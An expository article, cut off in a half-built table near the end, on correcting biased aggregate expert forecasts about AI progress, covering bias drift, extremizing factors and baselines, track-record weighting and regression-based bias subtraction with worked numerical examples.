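# Recalibrating aggregated expert forecasts about AI when their biases drift over time

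## What is being corrected, and how a bias can change

People planning around artificial intelligence often rely on an aggregate forecast, a single number that combines the forecasts of a group such as surveyed AI researchers or prediction market traders. If past aggregates have missed in the same direction, an analyst can shift the next one to compensate. This is an example of recalibration, which is any adjustment of a forecast after it is made that uses evidence about past errors. The shift works as long as the next error resembles the old ones. But forecasters also learn about their misses, and a group that knows it underestimated the pace of AI progress may already be predicting faster progress before the analyst makes the adjustment.

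The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy answer questions about AI roughly every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The panel's organisers wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

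Panellists could have read that post before they answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert now expected the longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need, to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If the panel was still making its old mistake, an analyst should raise the 3.4, probably by a lot. But if the panellists had already raised their own numbers after reading about their error, raising the forecast again would correct for the same error twice. The decision is harder because the error showed up on one benchmark and the new forecast is about another.

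### Forecasts, aggregates and scores

LEAP is an expert survey, in which researchers choose people for their knowledge and send them a questionnaire. Most surveys of AI experts pay a fixed sum or nothing, so respondents lose no money by answering carelessly, but LEAP ties part of the reward to accuracy. In a forecasting tournament, participants forecast many events over a set period, and a scoring rule announced in advance decides who wins. Most of today's superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, come from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran in the 2010s. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) compared forecasters across such settings, scoring people in polls on the accuracy of their probabilities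 and people in markets on their earnings.

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1 for the chance that an event will happen. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. Analysts like this scale because it shows large differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 that look small as percentages. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds and adds 0.70 to the log-odds, whereas going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41.

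Two simple ways of combining forecasts are the mean and the median. If five panellists give 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 85%, the mean is 30% and the median, the middle answer, is 20%. The 85% forecast pulls up the mean, but the median would be the same if that forecast were 35%. LEAP mostly reports medians, which Murphy and colleagues say perform quite well across contexts, and uses means where each person's probabilities have to add up to 100%.

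Once the answer to a question comes in, it is a resolved question and the forecasts can get a score. The usual one is the Brier score. For each question, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average the squares. Lower is better. Suppose a panel's aggregates for four AI milestones were 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%, and AI reached all of them except the third. The squared gaps are 0.64, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.81, and the Brier score is 0.525. Somebody who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. (Some authors also count the squared gap for "does not happen", which doubles every score, so Brier scores from different papers need a check before anyone compares them.)

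The score of 0.525 is bad, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The bias, b, shows this and is the average of forecast minus outcome. The gaps in the example are −0.8, −0.7, +0.4 and −0.9, so b is −0.5, meaning the panel's forecasts were on average 50 percentage points too low. The sign flips for forecasts of dates, because a panel that underestimates the pace of AI progress names years that are too late, which makes b positive.

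Calibration is a stricter standard than having no bias. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) defines forecasts as calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the events given that probability happen. Suppose a group gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, and 10% to an equal number of events that happen 30% of the time. Its errors cancel on average, so it has no bias, but both sets of forecasts are too extreme.

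Analysts can correct an aggregate forecast in several ways. Extremizing moves the aggregate probability further from a baseline, such as 50%, on the theory that averaging leaves it too close to that baseline. Track-record weighting gives more weight to forecasters who were more accurate before. Bias subtraction removes the group's estimated past bias from its new forecast. Much of the appeal of these corrections is that they don't require training people to judge better. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) notes that such training has proved difficult and often impractical.

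A correction has to be tested out of sample, meaning on forecasts that the analyst did not use to estimate it, because almost any correction looks good without such a test. To explain their procedure, Han and Budescu take a single inflation forecast from 2001, choose the adjustment that best fits the known outcome, and cut the forecast's Brier score from 0.112 to 0.062. Nobody could have picked that adjustment in 2001. Even a correction that passed an out-of-sample test last year can fail next year if the bias has changed, because the test covers only past questions.

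### Four ways a bias can drift

Drift is a change over time in the size or direction of a bias. The most important cause here is learning. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, attributes his own underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. He had often placed his forecasts about halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began after 2024. He had also misjudged benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate.

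One panellist's recollection is weak evidence about 339 experts, but the mechanism is plausible and older research supports it. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* cites experiments in which training, teamwork and prompt feedback improved people's calibration. It also cites a 1982 result by the statistician Philip Dawid that a forecaster who gets feedback and updates consistently by the rules of probability can expect to become calibrated. Murphy and colleagues intend to show LEAP panellists their own past performance and see whether it helps. If it does, the bias that outside analysts are trying to measure will shrink.

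A panel's membership can also change, as it has in long-running economic surveys for decades. *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2008) shows that people constantly join, leave and return to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Engelberg, Manski and Williams, in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, warn against reading a trend into the aggregates of such a survey, because a change in who answers looks just like a change in the respondents' views. How much this matters is less clear. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, found that both joiners and leavers gave less accurate probabilities for US inflation than regular participants, especially if joiners were assumed to need time to learn, but that the differences shrank once he allowed for individual differences between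 forecasters.

LEAP's organisers expect some attrition too. Nine months after their first wave, they repeated a question about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and compared only the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times. This is the right precaution, and they can take it only because they keep each person's answers.

A group's bias can also change because the questions change. Each LEAP wave has its own theme, such as AI in science, robotics, or geopolitics, and a group's error on one subject may not carry over to the next. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, participants underestimated the pace of progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The direction of the error can also differ within AI. Forecasters overestimated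 progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

Bias can also depend on the form of the question. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports on forecasters who were very well calibrated for events at a fixed time but too high for events whose timing could vary, giving 79% on average where 70% was right. An analyst who measures b on one format and subtracts it from the other will add an error. Some statistical models don't allow for such variation. The model in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), for example, uses the same set of bias terms for every question in the data.

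In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) extends this concern to track records. The people with the best reputations in AI forecasting earned them largely on technical questions, by trusting that straight lines on logarithmic graphs would continue. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly decide how AI goes, and that the same methods work poorly for predicting them. If so, weighting forecasters by track record would give the most influence to people who no longer have an advantage.

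Finally, a bias can change because AI progress speeds up or slows down while the forecasters' methods stay the same. A panel that always projects the old rate of progress will be about right in steady years and too slow in an acceleration. An acceleration may well be under way now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster progress would make a panel that is already too slow less accurate, but it would bring reality closer to the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than has occurred. The first estimate, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), put real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later one put it at about 75%.

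An analyst who looks only at scores will have trouble telling these causes apart. Take an invented panel that forecasts how far AI will climb on a benchmark. In year one the score rises by 30 points. A quarter of the panellists had predicted 25 and the rest 5, so the average forecast was 10 and the bias −20. In year two the bias is −5. Here are four histories that end there:

| What changed | Actual rise in year two | Average forecast | Bias |
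|---|---|---|---|
| The same people learned | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| The slower panellists quit | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| The organisers switched to a benchmark that moves less | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| Progress slowed on the old benchmark | 15 | 10 | −5 |

Recording the outcomes and forecasts alongside the bias helps a little, but distinguishing learning from departures requires each person's answers from both years, and distinguishing a new benchmark from slower progress requires someone to have asked the old question again. The likely bias in the third year also depends on the explanation. If people learned, a bias of −5 or closer to zero is a fair guess. If the panellists who expected slow progress quit, the bias depends on whom the organisers recruit to replace them. If the benchmark changed, the bias of −20 may return with the old benchmark, and if progress slowed, it may return when progress picks up.

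The bias may also only appear to have changed, by chance. AI benchmark scores tend to move together because one strong new model raises many of them at once, so a dozen questions resolved in the same year may amount to only a few independent tests. A single result can also depend on very few problems. According to a reader's comment under the institute's LiveCodeBench Pro post, GPT-5.2's 33% meant it solved five problems out of fifteen.

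### Questions that resolve soon and questions that do not

Everything so far assumes that someone can eventually observe the forecast error, which is true for short-run AI questions. For example, a benchmark score at the end of 2026, or the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at that date, will be public within a year or two of the forecast. The analyst can then compute b, try a correction and check whether it helped.

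Questions about timelines and risk are different, because analysts can watch the answers change without learning whether they are getting better. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for the year in which most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The organisers define it, roughly, as AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. No one has a value of b for that forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median in large surveys of AI researchers went from 2061 to 2047 in a few years, and treats it as an open question whether the researchers were responding to evidence or repeating an old habit of placing the event some 15 to 25 years ahead.

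The data so far offer little support for measuring the bias on short-run questions and applying it to long-run ones. The approach might still be right, since people who underrate next year's progress could well underrate the next twenty years' too. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them, and participants' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. That finding concerns which forecasters to trust and leaves open whether the whole group is biased in the same direction over one year and over twenty-five. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. LEAP's organisers expect their own questions for 2027 and 2030 to allow a more precise test.

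## Extremizing: why averages are too timid, and how far to move them

An analyst can extremize without knowing the bias b, which is useful for questions that won't resolve for decades. The case for extremizing rests on how averaging works, so it applies as much to a forecast about 2050 as to one about next year. If ten panellists each give a 70% chance that AI will reach some milestone, each for a different reason, their combined evidence is better than any one panellist's and should make them surer than 70%. But their mean and median are both 70%. Extremizing is meant to make up the difference.

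### Why averages lose confidence

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue that averaged forecasts are too timid because individual forecasts contain random error and because each forecaster knows they have only part of the relevant information.

Near either end of the probability scale, random errors can pull the mean forecast toward 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, and three panellists answer 81%, 95% and 98.8%. The lowest and highest answers are about equally wrong in log-odds, but in percentage points one is 14 too low and the other only 4 too high, so the mean is 92%. The median is 95%, and averaging the log-odds and converting back also gives 95%.

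Private evidence makes all three kinds of average too timid. People who know they have seen only some of the evidence sensibly hold back, so nobody's answer reflects what the whole group knows. If they all say 60%, every average is 60%, even if their combined evidence supports a higher number. LEAP mostly reports medians, so of the two effects, only this one gives an analyst a reason to extremize its numbers. Baron and colleagues suggest using the median to tell the effects apart because only one of them affects it.

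Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a general version in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. If forecasters are calibrated but disagree, any weighted average of their forecasts is too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The proof compares how much forecasts vary from question to question. Someone who knows nothing gives the base rate every time, and someone who knows everything gives only 0% or 100%, so better-informed calibrated forecasts vary more. A forecast that used the whole group's information would vary at least as much as the most variable member's, but averaging reduces variation. This is consistent with *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), which finds that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise and does little to combine what different people know.

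### The formula

The usual notation for the log-odds of p is logit(p). In its simplest form, extremizing multiplies the log-odds of the aggregate p by the extremizing factor d:

logit(p*) = d × logit(p)

With d = 2, an aggregate of 70% has log-odds of 0.847, which doubles to 1.695, or 84.5%. In odds, 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9. Setting d = 1 changes nothing, and d below 1 moves the forecast toward 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, applies the same rule to forecasts made by AI and notes that it leaves forecasts near 50% almost unchanged.

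That is because the rule has a hidden baseline of 50%, where the log-odds are zero. To use another baseline, p0, the analyst multiplies the distance from it:

logit(p*) = logit(p0) + d × (logit(p) − logit(p0))

If the baseline p0 is 30% instead of 50%, the panel's 70% forecast is twice as far from it in log-odds, 1.695 instead of 0.847. Doubling that distance gives 92.7%, eight points higher than with the 50% baseline, even though the forecast and d are the same.

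Many studies use the linear log-odds rule, logit(p*) = τ + d × logit(p), and estimate both d and the constant τ from past questions. This is the baseline formula in another form, with τ = (1 − d) × logit(p0). An analyst who fits a line to old forecasts therefore chooses a baseline without naming it. (If d = 2 and τ = 0.847, the baseline is 30%.)

### How overlapping evidence sets the factor

The best-known model comes from *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014). Roughly, each expert's log-odds are a fixed fraction of what the full evidence would justify, plus random error. Averaging the experts' log-odds removes most of the error, and multiplying that average by d undoes the shrinkage. *Extremizing with the logistic model*, a post on a statistics blog, gives a similar derivation in which d is 1 divided by the fraction,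 so forecasters who capture 58% of the available information need a factor of about 1.73. The 2014 model outperformed several standard methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. According to a forum summary, *Aggregating forecasts*, it did so even though its assumptions about how forecasts are distributed didn't fit the data.

The model doesn't explain why the fraction has the value it does. Bayes' rule gives an answer for two panellists who start from the same prior (the probability they held before seeing any private evidence). Say the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each panellist sees a separate piece of evidence and moves to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Each piece has multiplied the odds by about 3.9. If the pieces are independent given the outcome, somebody who saw both would multiply the odds by 3.9 twice and arrive at 62%. The baseline formula gives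 the same answer with p0 = 10% and d = 2. Adding the two log-odds without subtracting the prior's log-odds gives 15.5%, which is lower than either panellist's forecast even though both pieces of evidence raised the probability. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) points out that this sum counts the prior twice.

If both panellists had seen the same evidence, 30% would already be right and d would be 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) finds the same two values of d for a pair of forecasting models, and adds a case in which each model reports half the log-odds that its evidence justifies. The right factor is then 4, the product of 2 for the independent evidence and 2 for the halved log-odds.

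Real panels fall somewhere between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, treat the information that decides an event as a fixed total. Each of N experts knows a share δ of it, and any two experts have a fraction r of their knowledge in common. The factor is then

d = m × √((1 − δ) / (1 − mδ)), where m = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

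The formula applies to probits, a scale much like log-odds. The number m is roughly how many fully independent experts the panel is worth. For two experts who each know 30% of the total, d is 2.6 if they share nothing, 1.4 if they share half of what they know, and 1 if they share it all. When δ is small the square root is close to 1 and d is close to m, which depends on overlap and panel size like this:

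| Overlap r | 2 experts | 10 experts | 339 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 339.0 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column is for a panel the size of LEAP. If there is any real overlap in the forecasters' evidence, panel size soon stops mattering, because m can never exceed 1/r. The value of m then depends mainly on how much evidence they share, which nobody observes directly.

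The same paper proposes estimating δ and r from the forecasts themselves, which makes the method usable for a one-time event. People who share most of their evidence should give similar answers, so wide disagreement suggests diverse evidence. But careless answers also increase disagreement. If much of the spread is noise, an analyst who attributes it to diverse evidence will extremize too far.

### When the average is already too bold

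Overlap can shrink d, and it can also make the best forecast closer to the baseline than the average is. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) show this in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* and call the adjustment anti-extremizing. In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and each has seen how two earlier loans turned out. With no information, both would say 50%. The model adds one imaginary default and one imaginary repayment to whatever each expert has seen, so an expert who saw two defaults says 75%, and one who saw a default and a repayment says 50%. The average is 62.5%.

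If the experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 4/6, or 67%, so extremizing is correct. But if one loan was in both samples, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. Then there were three loans and two defaults, and the right answer is 3/5, or 60%, which is below the average. The experts give the same answers in both cases. This helps explain why, according to *Every pooling rule has its world*, a single factor can fix complete duplication but generally not partial sharing.

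Anti-extremizing, or moving the average back toward the base rate, may be common. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the method did this in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and much more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. The preprint tested the method on loan defaults and defective used cars, using forecasts from three algorithms trained on the same records. Their evidence probably overlapped more than a human panel's would, so I wouldn't apply those percentages to expert surveys. Forecasts on both sides of the base rate are still a useful warning sign, since an analyst can check for them before knowing any outcome.

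### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

An analyst who can't estimate how much the experts' information overlaps could look for an extremizing factor that does tolerably well at any level of overlap. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, imagine an adversary who picks the experts' information to make the analyst's method perform as badly as possible, subject to the condition that, roughly, each extra expert adds less than the one before. They measure a method by how much it improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' information. With seven experts, averaging guarantees at least 25% of the possible improvement, and averaging and then moving away from the prior guarantees at least 31%.

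These figures are low because the adversary is powerful. Even if we don't know only whether the experts' signals are identical or independent, no fixed factor works well in both cases, since identical signals need no extremizing and independent signals need a lot. The recommended factor is a compromise that grows with the number of experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73.

The theory is about quantities such as economic growth, which aren't probabilities, so forecasts of them can't be pushed toward 0 or 1 and need a baseline to move away from. In the opening example, growth has averaged 3%, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, for a mean of 1.3%. For three experts, the factor is about 1.41. Multiplying the mean's distance from 3% by this factor lowers the forecast to 0.6%.

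*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) applies the result to probabilities by multiplying log-odds by the factor. The factor is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.62 for ten, and close to 1.73 for more than fifty. With a 50% baseline, a factor of 1.73 turns 70% into 81%. This is a convenient default, and Sevilla found that it did well on old questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. But the step from quantities to log-odds is Sevilla's own, and he reports that Neyman had doubts about it and thought the factor should ultimately come from data. The data also leave the factor uncertain, as Sevilla quotes a range of 1.16 to 3.92 for the best factor in the 2014 geopolitical forecasts.

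### Choosing the baseline

The baseline can matter more than the factor because it determines the direction of the move. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, and extremizing should push the forecast up. Extremizing from a 50% baseline would push it down.

For small risks, the choice of baseline makes a very large difference. Suppose a panel puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 3%, and an analyst extremizes with d = 2. The result is 0.1% from a 50% baseline and 8.7%, about ninety times higher, from a 1% baseline. From a 3% baseline, the forecast doesn't change. The results differ because a forecast of 3% is strong evidence against a catastrophe if the baseline is 50%, but evidence for one if the baseline is 1%.

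It's hard to say which baseline is right here, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no useful base rate. In theory, the baseline should be the shared prior, the probability the panellists held before their private evidence moved them, but a survey that asks only for final probabilities doesn't record it. Where past outcomes are available, Sevilla hesitantly recommends the historical share of questions that resolved "yes". On Metaculus that share was 36%, and using it gave better scores than a 50% baseline, though he calculated it from the same questions he was scoring.

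Peker and Wilkening (2025), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, estimate the prior by asking forecasters one additional question. Each person gives a probability and a guess at the average probability that others will give. Someone with no private evidence will give the prior as both answers, because they have no reason to expect others to lean either way. Someone whose evidence points up will expect others to lean up too, but less strongly. The analyst fits a line through everyone's pairs of answers, and the estimated prior is the point on the line where the two answers are equal.

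Suppose, as an invented example, that guess about others = 0.28 + 0.6 × own probability. The guess and the forecaster's own probability are equal at 70%. If the average forecast is 60%, it is below that point, so the group's private evidence points down, even though 60% is above one half. With d = 3, extremizing the average away from 50% gives 77%, while extremizing it away from 70% gives 38%.

In a 2022 draft, Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 910 tasks. Most were simple true-or-false scientific statements, and the others covered state capitals, art prices and American football. People tended to lean toward "true". The average was above 50% for 263 of the 473 false statements, so ordinary extremizing would have made those forecasts worse. Extremizing with the estimated prior put 433 of the 473 on the correct side, but it also raised the number of true statements on the wrong side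 from 21 to 167 out of 437. Overall, the number of tasks on the correct side rose from 626 to 703, and the resulting probabilities were better calibrated than those from ordinary extremizing.

I think this is the most promising answer to the baseline problem for AI surveys, since it needs no past data and works on a single question. It assumes that evidence for true statements is, on average, as strong relative to the prior as evidence against false ones. That may not hold for a panel guessing at catastrophe risk, and the method's tests used trivia with known answers. The analyst also has to choose d. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2016) avoids the extra question by using the skewness of the forecasts (how lopsided their distribution is) to look for a contrarian minority.

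### What a fixed factor holds constant

An analyst who keeps using the same d assumes that the overlap in the panel's evidence stays the same. That overlap can grow just because panellists read the same reports. In the table above, the factor for a ten-person panel falls from 3.1 to 1.8 as overlap rises from 25% to 50%. With a 50% baseline, a factor of 3.1 moves a 70% aggregate to 93%, while a factor of 1.8 moves it to 82%.

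The factor also stays correct only if the forecasters' own caution doesn't change. The two models that halve their log-odds need a factor of 4. If the evidence justifies 70% for each of them, they report about 60%, and the factor correctly turns this into 84.5%. If they stop halving and report 70%, the same factor produces 96.7%. Human forecasters would cause the same error if they learned that averages are too timid and extremized their own answers.

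The baseline can also change. Suppose 30% of AI questions used to resolve "yes", but the rate rises to 60% because progress speeds up or the organisers choose easier thresholds. Extremizing a 45% aggregate with d = 2 gives 61% with the old baseline and 31% with the new one. Sevilla recommends using a historical baseline only where the rate has been fairly constant, which is unlikely for questions about AI.

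Even the partial-information theory needs some stability, because it assumes calibrated forecasters. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar say that an analyst can in principle calibrate the forecasts first, by replacing each probability with how often events given that probability happened in the past, but that this takes a fairly long history and forecasts whose properties don't change over time.

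## Weighting by track record and subtracting past bias

Weighting forecasters by track record and subtracting the group's past bias both require resolved questions, usually more than a new panel has. An analyst can extremize a forecast without knowing the panel's past accuracy.

### Weights from past errors

The simplest weighting rule uses each person's mean squared error (MSE), the average of their squared misses on resolved questions. Each forecaster's weight is inversely proportional to it:

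w_i = (1/MSE_i) / (1/MSE_1 + … + 1/MSE_N)

Suppose two panellists forecast benchmark scores, and Ana typically misses by 10 points and Ben by 15. Their mean squared errors (MSEs) are 100 and 225, so weighting them inversely to MSE gives Ana 69% of the weight and Ben 31%. If Ana now forecasts 40 and Ben 60, the weighted forecast is 46, compared with a simple average of 50. Capistrán and Timmermann give equal weights to forecasters whose records are too short to use.

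These weights are the best possible only if both people are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give the general formula for two unbiased forecasters, in which Ana's weight is

w = (σ_B² − σ_AB) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of their errors and σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how much the errors move together. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, Ana should get 86% of the weight. At two thirds, she should get all of it, because Ben's forecast then adds nothing to hers. Panellists who read the same reports probably have correlated errors, so the simple rule gives weaker forecasters too much weight. However, the simple rule doesn't require the analyst to estimate any covariances.

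On yes-or-no questions, the simple rule gives forecasters nearly equal weights even when their accuracy differs. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) gives the expected squared error on a question as p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the event's true probability and q is the forecast. The forecaster controls only the second term. In his model tournament, where true probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 95%, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.1675. A forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 points averages about 0.178, and one who is off by 15 points averages about 0.190. Weighting these two forecasters in inverse proportion to their scores gives them 52% and 48%, whereas the same errors in forecasting benchmark scores gave 69% and 31%.

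### How much worse the crowd does without a person

A good score may also mean that the questions were easy. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much each person improves the crowd's average forecast. They score that average from 0 to 100, where a forecast of 50% earns 75, then score it again without that person. The person's contribution is the average difference between the two scores over all the questions they answered.

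Suppose four panellists give a milestone a 20% chance, a fifth gives it 70%, and the milestone is reached. The average forecast is 30%, which scores 51. Without the fifth panellist, the average is 20% and the score is 36, so that person contributed +15. Removing one of the other four raises the score to about 54, so each of them contributed about −3. If all five had said 90%, each would have an excellent individual score but a contribution of zero.

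Budescu and Chen drop forecasters with negative contributions and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions. In a leave-one-out test, this closed about 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score, while weighting forecasters by their own scores did worse than the plain average. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a tournament that ran for several years.

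The method is useful because it rewards people for being right when most others are wrong, but a lucky contrarian gets the same reward. In the example, one surprising outcome earned the fifth panellist 15 points. To limit this problem, Budescu and Chen count only people who answered at least ten questions, though ten is still a small number.

### Test questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's method weights experts without waiting for the outcomes of their forecasts. The analyst asks them test questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't, then gives more weight to experts whose confidence matches their accuracy. An expert who is 90% sure of each of twenty answers and gets eighteen right should get more weight than one who is equally sure and gets twelve right.

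Budescu and Chen report that comparisons by other researchers generally favoured Cooke's weights over both equal weights and the single best expert. They also relay a warning that Cooke's method can give a few people too much weight, which is a problem if the test questions differ from the real ones. This matters for AI timelines, because the test questions would have to be about something else, such as past benchmark scores or company revenues.

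As a shortcut, a panel's organisers could also test forecasters' general skill on the first day. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of events.

### How many questions separate skill from luck

In Aldous's simulated tournaments of 100 questions, a forecaster who was off by 10 points outscored one who was off by 15 only 78% of the time. A normal approximation to his model gives about 66% after 25 questions and reaches 95% only after about 400. A panel that resolves ten questions a month would need more than three years to resolve that many.

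*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus staff member, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares a perfect forecaster with one whose answers are off by 6.5 points on average, and the worse forecaster wins about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test detects the difference less than half the time. A real panel would need even more questions, because both simulations treat questions as independent and those about AI benchmarks are not.

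Picking the best of many people is harder than comparing two. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. Less accurate forecasters can win by luck. On 100 questions that are all true coin flips, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores exactly 25 in total, where lower is better. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random expects to score 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. Among a couple of hundred such people, some will be lucky enough to beat the perfect forecaster. The effect is weaker if even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous's model also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent of each other, which he concedes isn't true of real forecasters.

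In their review of ways to find skilled forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. This can work because the selected group will be better on average, even if some members got in by luck. Setting precise weights for individuals is much harder, because 100 questions provide little evidence about any one person's skill.

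### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long found that a plain average of forecasts repeatedly beats weights fitted to past performance, even though the weights should do better because they use information the average ignores. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits the puzzle's name to a 2004 paper by James Stock and Mark Watson. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best weighting schemes were often those that adapted to the data little or not at all.

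The usual explanation is that even the best weights improve little on a plain average, so errors in estimating them can easily outweigh the gain. Suppose two unbiased forecasters have uncorrelated errors and mean squared errors (MSEs) of 100 and 150. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give a combined MSE of 60, only 4% lower than the plain average's 62.5. If a short record leads the analyst to choose 80% and 20% instead, or 40% and 60%, the MSE is 70, which is 12% worse than the plain average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the analyst needs roughly 23 resolved questions, even with only two forecasters, before estimated weights do better on average than equal ones.

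A larger panel has more weights to estimate, and so more room for error. Capistrán and Timmermann simulated 20 forecasters over 50 periods in a setting where equal weights were best. Weights from a least-squares regression, which picks the weights that would have fitted the past most closely, had up to 1.79 times the squared error of the plain average. Following whoever had the best record so far raised that ratio to 3.79. Inverse-MSE weights, which stay close to equal, did slightly better than the plain average. For a panel the size of LEAP with only a few dozen resolved questions, least squares has no unique solution, because there are more weights than outcomes.

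One compromise is to mix least-squares weights with equal weights. In the most cautious version Capistrán and Timmermann tried, with 20 forecasters and 50 past outcomes, the mix is 29% least-squares and 71% equal.

Frazier and colleagues add that real gains from weighting are hard to detect. In their simulations, when the best weight on one of two forecasts was 25%, tests comparing fitted weights with equal ones detected the difference less than half the time in samples of under 1,000 observations. They show that the puzzle goes away if the analyst estimates the forecasting models and the weights in one step. This helps when combining statistical models but not expert forecasts, because an analyst cannot re-estimate how a panellist makes forecasts.

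*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* mentions changes in the process behind the data as another suspected cause. In that case a long record doesn't help much either, because the older part shows how forecasters did under different conditions.

### Subtracting bias with a regression

A more basic limit of weighting is that it cannot correct a panel whose forecasts are all too low. If forecasts of a benchmark's gain range from 5 to 25 points and the actual gain is 30, every weighted average will be too low, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. To correct the error, the analyst has to shift the aggregate itself.

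The simplest way is to subtract the past bias b from the new forecast. A more flexible way is to fit a straight line through past outcomes and past aggregates:

outcome = α + β × aggregate forecast + error

The intercept α corrects an error that is the same size every time, and the slope β corrects one that grows with the forecast. Simple subtraction is the special case where β is 1 and α is −b. Here is an invented record of a panel that forecasts how many points a benchmark score will rise:

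| Aggregate forecast | Actual rise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 |
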